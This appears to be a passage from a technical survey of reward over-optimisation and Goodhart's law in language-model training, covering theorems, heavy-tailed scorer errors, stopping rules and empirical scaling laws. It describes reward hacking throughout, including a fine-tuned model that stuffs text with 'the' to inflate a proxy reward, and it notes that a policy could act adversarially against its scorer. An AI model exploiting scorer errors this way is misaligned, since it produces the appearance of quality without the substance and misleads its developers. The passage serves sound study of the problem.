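By the theorem, the average true reward is either monotonic in the pressure or has exactly one interior extremum. The tilted policy meets the first two conditions because the ratio of its density at pressure λ₂ to its density at λ₁ is proportional to exp((λ₂ − λ₁) · x), and the derivative of its log density with respect to λ is x minus the average of x. The theorem also requires a non-negative reward. Any bounded reward can be made non-negative by adding a constant, which doesn't move the turning points of its average.

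Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible regimes by how the true reward changes with the score at the two ends of the score range.

| Regime | At the lowest scores | At the highest scores | True reward as θ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising or flat | Rising or flat | Keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
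| Immediate decline | Falling or flat | Falling or flat | Keeps falling |

Steady improvement is one of the theorem's possible outcomes, despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". The classification also covers settings of θ that favour low scores, whereas training starts at the reference policy. If that policy already produces mostly good outputs and a fair number of exploits, the covariance can be negative at λ = 0. The true reward then falls from the start, although the table would still classify the case as reward hacking.

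A more serious problem is that the theorem is false as stated. One counterexample that meets all the conditions has four outputs with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities in the ratio 1 : 10⁻² : 10⁻⁶ : 10⁻¹². Under the tilted policy, the average true reward rises from 0.01 at λ = 0 to 0.83 at λ = 6.9, falls to 0.17 at λ = 11.5, and rises again to 0.91 at λ = 16.1. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with θ.

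An extra condition repairs the result. Let G(s) be the average true reward of reference outputs with score s, and suppose that G rises to a single peak and then falls. For any level c, the tilted policy's true reward is above c exactly when

Σ_s p(s) · (G(s) − c) · exp(λs) > 0

where p(s) is the reference probability of score s. If the scores are whole numbers from zero up, the sum is a polynomial in exp(λ). By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign. Here the coefficients change sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back. The true reward can therefore exceed c over only one unbroken range of pressures, which rules out a second rise after a fall. The three-output example has a single-peaked G, with values of 0, 1 and −1. In the counterexample, G goes up, down and up again.

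Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for best-of-n in *Whether or Where?*. The curve of true reward against n has no more turning points than the curve of true reward against an output's score rank. If the rank curve has a single peak, it is safe to stop at the first n where another sample brings no gain, because no later n does better. Otherwise, stopping at the first decline may miss a higher peak. Khalaf and colleagues tune n and λ by searching for the one value at which the derivative is zero, which may miss a higher peak for the same reason.

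Averaging over prompts can violate the condition even if every prompt satisfies it. Gui and colleagues give an example in which the true reward peaks early for an easy group of prompts and late for a hard group, so the average can have several turning points.

They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. In one of the 65 pairings of model and task, the share of correct answers clearly rose and then fell as n increased. In three others, selection did harm as soon as n exceeded 1. All four were on the same code-generation benchmark. The other 61 pairings are reassuring only up to n = 32, since a decline caused by rarer outputs would appear only at larger n.

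### The geometry of a turn

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward starts to fall. They study small decision problems in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. They describe each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's average reward. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all achievable policies fill a convex region with flat sides. Each reward function has a direction in which its average rises fastest, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies the same way.

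An optimiser that follows the steepest ascent on the proxy first moves straight in the proxy's direction. The true reward rises too if the angle between its direction and the proxy's is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a boundary of the feasible region and has to continue along it in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let the proxy be x + y and the true reward x − y/2, so that their gradients are about 72 degrees apart, and let x be at most 1 and y at most 2. Starting from (0, 0), the optimiser moves diagonally to (1, 1), where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. It can no longer increase x, which would raise both rewards, so it increases only y, which raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. It ends at (1, 2), with a proxy of 3 and a true reward of 0.

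In the three-output example, the probability of ordinary outputs can't fall below zero. The tilted policy follows a smooth curve instead of turning sharply at this limit, but the cause is similar.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that each successive stretch of the steepest path gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, so the path turns further and further away from the proxy's own direction. They argue that this makes a fall in true reward more likely as pressure grows. In their experiments on grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They built the proxies by blending the true reward with a second, random reward, so that percentage depends on how they chose the blends and is weak evidence about language models.

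### Stopping before the turn

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping without observing the true reward, provided that one knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. (This θ is unrelated to the parameter in the single-turn theorem.) Suppose the next step points at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Some true reward within θ of the proxy would fall on that step if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ, and cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the length ‖r̂‖ of the proxy's vector. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

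(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖r̂‖

In the two-dimensional example, ‖r̂‖ is 1.41 and the threshold is 1.34. The optimiser gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the diagonal stretch, so it continues. Along the wall it would gain only 1, so the rule stops it at (1, 1), where the true reward along this path is highest. If someone had wrongly set θ to 30 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.71 and the optimiser would have continued to the end.

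If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. The worst case is taken over every true reward of a given size within the angle θ of the proxy. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as *any* permitted true reward would fall, when most would still be rising. If the true reward in the example were x + y/2, which is 18 degrees from the proxy, stopping at (1, 1) would give 1.5 instead of the 2 available at the end of the path.

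The rule is hard to use on a language model, first because θ is hard to choose. In a one-step problem, cos θ is the correlation between the two rewards when every possible output counts equally. In the three-output example, treating each kind as a single output, that correlation is −0.5 and θ is 120 degrees, although the correlation among reference outputs is 0.95. A developer who estimated θ from reference outputs would get about 18 degrees and wrongly conclude that it was safe to optimise hard against the scorer. Weighting every possible string equally would be no more useful, because almost all strings are gibberish that neither policy would produce.

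## Which scoring errors are harmless and which are ruinous

Some scoring errors only waste optimisation, and the outputs keep improving however low the temperature goes. Others eventually make the outputs worse as the temperature falls. Which happens depends on how the errors are distributed, especially on whether the worst outputs have the largest errors. A scorer's accuracy on reference outputs doesn't show which kind of errors it makes.

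### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Answer length can illustrate each.

In the *regressional* kind, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. If length is only a rough guide to quality, then on average the longest answers will be good, but their scores will be too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

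In the *extremal* kind, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An example is the scorer described earlier that keeps rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

The *causal* kind arises when someone raises the proxy without affecting the goal. Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be long, so the scorer learns to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative.

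The *adversarial* kind requires an agent whose goals differ from the developer's. For example, a company that knew the scorer favoured long answers could publish long passages praising its product, so that a chatbot trained on them would recommend it. The policy could also be the adversary. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for that, but warn that the trends they measured may no longer hold once models are capable of it.

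These kinds often occur together, and the causal kind partly depends on how the optimisation works. The tilted policy only reweights the reference policy's outputs, and it keeps the original proportions among outputs with the same score. If the reference policy's long answers are more informative, making them more common also adds information. The causal kind appears when training lengthens answers in some other way.

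Gao and colleagues expect that extremal errors caused most of the declines they observed. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal errors are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

### Independent noise

Write the score as r̂ = r + ξ, where ξ is the error. Suppose that, among reference outputs for a prompt, r and ξ are independent and normally distributed. With equal variances, as in the earlier example, the true reward gains half a point for each point of score. Gao and colleagues prove the general formula:

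gain in r = [ Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(ξ)) ] · gain in r̂

If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a poor scorer's noise has a standard deviation of 2, the true reward's share of the score's variance is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. At β = 0.5, the score rises by 10 points and the true reward by 2, with a KL divergence of 10 nats. As in the equal-variance case, the true reward never declines. Gao and colleagues saw declines, so they infer that their scorers had some other kind of error.

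A perfect scorer at β = 0.5 would also have raised the true reward by 2 points, but with only 2 nats of drift. The true reward matches a perfect scorer's for other distributions too, as long as r and ξ are independent and the average of exp(ξ/β) is finite. The weight exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(ξ/β), and under these conditions the second factor cancels when we renormalise the distribution of r. The noise therefore adds drift without changing the true reward at any given β, and lowering β can't reduce the true reward.

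*Embedded Agency* calls regressional errors the easiest to beat, with the advice "just use Bayes!" In the example above, the Bayesian correction multiplies each score's distance from the average by 0.2. This predicts the true reward accurately but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, and it affects the policy in the same way as multiplying β by five. The correction changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others.

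### Heavy tails

The average of exp(ξ/β) can be infinite if very large errors are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, calls a distribution of scores *heavy-tailed* if, for every t > 0,

exp(t · x) · P(r̂ > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Lognormal distributions and power laws have heavy tails, while normal distributions have light ones.

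The paper's first theorem is that if the scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an average score above any level we choose and a KL divergence below any limit we choose, however small. The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add about c points or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

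(c/t) · ( −ln P(r̂ > t) )

If r̂ has a heavy tail, −ln P(r̂ > t) eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t increases. If r̂ is normally distributed, the same quantity grows like t², so the penalty increases with t.

Suppose a score exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x above 1, and let c be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold 1% of the time. Its average score rises by 15 points, and its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 outputs. The average score still rises by 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Almost none of the outputs have changed, so if the true reward has a light tail, its average barely changes. The paper calls this combination of very high proxy reward and no real improvement in true reward *catastrophic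 Goodhart*.

Heavy tails also mean that the tilted policy doesn't exist at any temperature. The normalising constant Z, the average of exp(λr̂) under the reference policy, is at least exp(λt) · P(r̂ > t) for every threshold t. By the definition above, that bound grows without limit as t increases, so Z is infinite at every λ > 0. The objective therefore has no maximum for training to approach, and raising β doesn't help. A stricter penalty than KL, such as a Rényi divergence of high enough order, can heavily penalise policies that exploit the tail.

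The fourth theorem gives a much better result for light tails. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The cancellation described earlier gives a short proof and also shows that "light-tailed" has to mean lighter than *every* exponential. If the error exceeded x with probability exp(−x), Z would be infinite for every β of 1 or less, and there would be no optimal policy.

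KL divergence is only part of the cause. Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimiser that draws outputs from the reference policy and keeps only those that score above a threshold t. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept outputs returns to the reference average as t increases. If the error's tail is instead light enough, and the true reward again has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

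An output with a true reward of 3 needs an error of 997 to reach a threshold of 1,000, while one with a true reward of 0 needs an error of 1,000. If errors exceed x with probability x⁻³, the better output is only 0.9% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and the threshold is 10, the better output is about 170 billion times more likely to pass.

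### Do real scorers have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 passages written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama passages. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

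Sampling seldom finds extreme scores, so they also ran an automated search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.2377, while Llama's average was 0.3329. The logarithm of the sequence's probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats

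and its average score would rise by 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. The paper prints a gain of 0.0257, which is what one gets by adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. Either figure is tiny. Someone who spent 13.35 nats on keeping only the highest-scoring Llama outputs could restrict the policy to the top 1.6 in a million. If the scores are normally distributed, all of those are more than 4.6 standard deviations above average.

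This is decent evidence that these two scorers don't have the kind of tail the first theorem requires. It is weaker evidence about what happens under strong optimisation. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can produce only such outputs at a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the score rather than the error, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't guarantee it.

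Strictly speaking, no real scorer has a heavy tail, because a model with a limited context can only read finitely many inputs and so has a highest score. Z is therefore finite and the tilted policy exists. But this offers little protection if the highest score is large enough. Suppose that ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that one output in a billion is an exploit with a score of 1,000. Exploits make up most of the policy's outputs once 1,000/β exceeds ln(10⁹), or about 20.7, which happens when β falls below 48. At β = 48, tilting raises the average of the ordinary scores by only 0.02, so no temperature lets a developer benefit from the ordinary differences in score without filling the policy with exploits.

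The first theorem establishes that catastrophic policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that other policies also score highly, and that which kind emerges depends on how training proceeds. To check that training can go wrong in this way, they fine-tuned Pythia 1B on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", adjusting the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it produced passages crammed with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this. But clipping can do harm in other settings, because a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

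In simulations of best-of-n with independent errors and n up to 65,536, the true reward of the selected output kept rising when the errors were normal. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose and then began to fall at an n between 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases. The heavy-tailed errors in those six cases had half the standard deviation of the true reward, so the scorer would have looked accurate on ordinary outputs.

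### Errors that depend on quality

If real scorers have light tails, and independent light-tailed errors are harmless, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that the errors weren't independent of quality. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Dependence can do harm even when the errors are normal and average zero for outputs of every quality. Suppose that outputs with true reward v have normal errors with standard deviation τ. Their average weight under tilting is then

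exp( λv + λ²τ²/2 ) = exp( λ · (v + λτ²/2) )

If scoring errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ, outputs of true value v gain probability, on average, as if they had accurate scores of v + λτ²/2, where λ is the optimisation pressure. Outputs with noisier scores therefore get a larger bonus, and the bonus grows with λ. It cancels if τ is the same for all outputs, but if scores are noisier for bad outputs, it favours those outputs.

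Suppose half of the reference policy's outputs are good, with a true reward of 1 and a scoring error with standard deviation 0.5. The other half are poor, with a true reward of 0 and a scoring error with standard deviation 1.5.

| λ | β | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | → ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6.74 | 0.002 |

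The true reward peaks at β = 2 and then collapses, although the scorer is right on average about both kinds of output. Learned scorers seem likely to show this pattern, because they are trained on few strange outputs and may rate them erratically.

Kwa and colleagues give a related example to show that being unbiased doesn't make errors harmless. The true reward is normally distributed, and the scorer is exact for outputs whose true reward is more than one point from the average but adds normal noise to the rest. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of outputs scoring above it tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because the better outputs within the noisy range exceed the threshold more often. The example still supports their point, since with a perfect scorer the average would rise without limit.

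When the true reward and the error are *jointly* normal, dependence has a simpler effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, find that the true reward's share of the proxy gain becomes

( Var(r) + Cov(r, ξ) ) / ( Var(r) + Var(ξ) + 2 · Cov(r, ξ) )

They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive share. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. If Var(r) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and the covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point. The share is the same at every pressure, so the true reward either always rises or always falls as pressure increases. It can rise and then fall only if the true reward and the error are not jointly normal.

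### Benign, weak and strong regimes

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also model optimisation as keeping only the highest-scoring fraction of candidates. They call the result *weak* Goodhart if the correlation between score and true reward among those kept falls to about zero, and *strong* Goodhart if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi later added a *benign* regime, in which the correlation vanishes but the true reward still approaches its maximum. They also redefined the weak regime as one where the true reward stays below some level short of its maximum, and the strong regime as one where it approaches its minimum.

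The table applies the later definitions to cases from both papers.

| True reward | Error | True reward as selection tightens | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises to a plateau | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Weak |
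| Exponential | Power law, larger on poor outputs | Falls towards zero, its minimum | Strong |
| Negative, with no lower limit | Power law, heavier tail on worse outputs | Falls without limit | Strong |

The third case counts as strong under the 2024 definition because the correlation turns negative. The change of definition matters when comparing the papers, since returning to the unselected average is a much milder failure than reaching the worst possible outcome.

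In the normal case, a correlation near zero among the selected outputs is not a problem. Strict selection leaves only a narrow range of scores, and within that range noise hides the relationship. The selected outputs are still better than those a looser threshold would have admitted.

In the last two cases the error depends on quality. In the fourth, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the true reward falls *faster* when the error's tail is lighter, because in their construction a large error is then a stronger sign of a bad output. In the fifth, El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the error an average of zero and the same variance at every level of quality. Only its extremes vary with quality, but that is enough to drive the average true reward towards minus infinity. Checking a scorer for bias and uneven noise would not reveal this problem.

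El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rule of thumb from power-law errors. If the score and the true reward have a correlation of ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula allows selection down to about two in 100 billion before the correlation becomes weak. The rule is best read as a warning about how much depends on the tail. It doesn't hold for every case with power-law errors. When they also gave the true reward a power-law tail, the harm began at a far smaller fraction.

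One of their simulations has a more familiar kind of error. A recommendation algorithm adapts to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it has already shown. The measure used to choose between algorithms underestimates this shift, but its correlation with the user's actual satisfaction is still 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on this measure had an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best candidate reached 56,539.

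*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from these results that the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The favourable theorems do rest on narrow assumptions, and reference outputs alone don't reveal the turning point. But the theorems on the strong regime also rest on particular constructions, and they describe a limit of unbounded selection that no real system reaches. An error that hasn't been proved harmless isn't necessarily ruinous at the pressures developers use. Developers who can't predict the turning point may also still detect it by measuring true quality as the pressure rises.

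### How much a safe scorer has to know

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a scorer must contain before an agent can safely maximise the score. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. The designer must choose the scorer without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

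They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which is no higher than what the best policy could achieve without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Let q be a baseline that slightly exceeds the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary, uninformed scorer. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could produce any one particular outcome. If the agent's performance is at least V†, the scorer must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

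(1/p) · [ V† · log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) · log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)) ]

The second factor is a KL divergence, which grows as safe outcomes become rarer. To see where 1/p comes from, suppose all outcomes are divided into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the scorer has to give a safe outcome the highest score in every group, and this takes separate information for each group.

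With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so reaching the bound with comparisons alone would take billions of them. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, and a scorer built on a language model has already learned a good deal about human preferences from far more text than that. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. But the second factor in the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one, so it would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were unimaginably rare.

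The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. But learned scorers are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The bound remains large if the agent can seldom reach any given group, which the authors consider likely. It is an open question whether human preferences have enough structure to escape the bound, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

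Both theorems concern an agent that maximises the score completely, which corresponds to β → 0. For limited pressure, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their reference is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, which they tilt by the expected score, with λ in the same role as here. If some of those policies are actually better than others, then for any positive number of bits there is a scorer with at most that much information, and a pressure λ > 0, at which the agent outperforms the uninformed policies. This agrees with the covariance identity, by which a scorer with any positive covariance with the true reward helps at low enough pressure. The theorem guarantees only that some such scorer and pressure exist, and doesn't show how to calculate a safe λ for a scorer that a developer already has.

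## What experiments measure as pressure rises

To plot the true reward against pressure, researchers need to judge hundreds of outputs at each of many levels of optimisation and average the results. Paying people to do this is expensive, so most experiments use a large reward model, the gold model, instead. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for the true reward. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, the proxy, and later scores the policies optimised against that proxy.

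### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues introduced this method. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They optimised policies against each proxy using either best-of-n or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

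Because reward tends to grow with the square root of the KL divergence, they measured distance from the reference policy as d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the average gold reward R, measured relative to the reference policy:

R = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n

R = d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b differ between methods and proxies. The peak is where the derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b · ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b · d. By these formulas, the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and e², or about 7.4,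 times for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the gold rewards in this new range well.

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the reference policy, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite, while Mroueh's bound limits the gain to a fixed multiple of d when rewards are sub-Gaussian. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed a third constant. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. To use either law, a developer has to estimate a and b from some measurements of the true reward.

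For the tilted policy, a formula like the best-of-n one follows from the covariance identity when the pressure is low. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that

gain in r = A · d + B · d² + terms of order d³

A = √2 · Cov(r, r̂) / s

B = E[(r − E[r]) · Z²] − (2/3) · E[(r − E[r]) · Z] · E[Z³]

where s is the standard deviation of the score, Z is the score minus its average and divided by s, and all averages are under the reference policy. (They use d for the KL divergence itself.) If B is negative, this has the same form as the best-of-n law. But they tested it only up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 is already at 0.19. The expansion therefore doesn't explain why the law works at 10 nats. B can also be a poor guide to what happens later. In the earlier example with ordinary outputs, good outputs and exploits, B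 is +0.20, although the true reward eventually falls below its starting value.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and higher gold rewards. With the policy's size and the training data fixed, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a lower b but nearly the same a. The peak's location is very sensitive to b. If a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats but raises the gold reward at the peak only from 1.36 to 1.79.

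More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data repeatedly didn't make up for the shortage. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data.

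A larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy began with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same. Two sizes are weak evidence about larger models.

### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n to reach a given reward. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with ln n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same difference. When PPO and best-of-n policies had the same average proxy reward, human raters judged their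 summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model.

The tilted policy reaches its average score with the least possible KL divergence, so if another policy has the same average score but a higher KL divergence, the excess did not raise the score. If training also shifts a policy's choice between two equally good phrasings from 50–50 to 90–10, that adds 0.37 nats, as in the example at the start. Ten independent shifts of this kind add 3.7 nats, about as much as best-of-100, without changing the proxy reward or the true reward.

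We therefore can't infer much about a safe KL limit for PPO from a safe limit for best-of-n. The two methods look more alike when we plot the gold reward against the proxy reward. PPO at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but peaked at a higher gold reward. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

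### How data limits the useful budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. Given M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue that the attainable gain grows as

√( min{ log M, K } )

In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to any given prompt. The policy must choose a suitable response, and all it knows about the rewards comes from the comparisons. Whoever chose the pairs to compare did so without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that

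gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first applies the earlier square-root bound to the true reward, so the gain is at most σ · √(2K), where K is the KL budget.

The second bound uses the comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data give the policy no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only the average reward. The policy's gain therefore can't exceed the gain from picking the best of about 2pM random draws, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ · √(2 ln N) above the mean.

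Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons, a reference policy and a scorer that together come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and p√M are large. The comparisons cover every pair among roughly √(2M) responses, so the scorer can rank them all.

They advise letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the comparisons' information unused, and they warn that a larger one risks over-optimisation. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data bound only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The recommended budget also depends on p, which nobody knows for a real task. At a million comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is 14.5 if p = 1 but 9.9 if p = 0.01. The theory therefore gives the rate at which to increase a budget as data accumulate, but not the budget's actual size.

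The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. The scorer in the proof is a *posterior mean*, the average true reward of a response given all the comparison results. On average over possible rewards and datasets, the true reward of any policy based on those results equals its proxy reward. A larger budget lets the optimiser choose from more policies, so the expected proxy reward, and therefore the expected true reward, can only rise or level off. In this model, exceeding the recommended budget brings little benefit but does no harm. A learned scorer can do harm because it may give a high score to an output unlike any in its training data, whereas a posterior mean would give that output only the average reward.

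### Testing the 2026 law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimised by best-of-n and by exponential tilting, which computes the tilted policy exactly for that pool of responses, without training. For each M they recorded the highest gold reward across the pressures they tried, then fitted a curve through ten values of M.

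For the 0.6-billion proxy under best-of-n, a straight line in √log M had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse. When the gold model's labels were drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, log M fitted slightly better than √log M (0.954 against 0.951). Statistical tests found no significant difference between log M and √log M for this proxy in any setting. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured √log M, although for the largest under tilting its R² was only slightly higher (0.970 against 0.963).

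The two curves are hard to tell apart because, between M = 600 and M = 300,000, √log M deviates from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. The experiments establish that the best attainable gain grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, but they are weak evidence for the square root. They also show no obvious sign of the threshold at 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found.

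The effect of M is also hard to interpret because the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of topics. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on only two prompts would probably give much worse results than the curve predicts.

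The advice about K remains largely untested, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the KL divergence at which it occurs. Best-of-8,192 also reaches only 8.0 nats, and with 300,000 comparisons log(pM) exceeds that unless p is below about 1%. Encouragingly, the law fitted well even though the gold rewards for individual prompts weren't exactly normal. Their distributions were skewed towards low values in all four examples that the paper examines.

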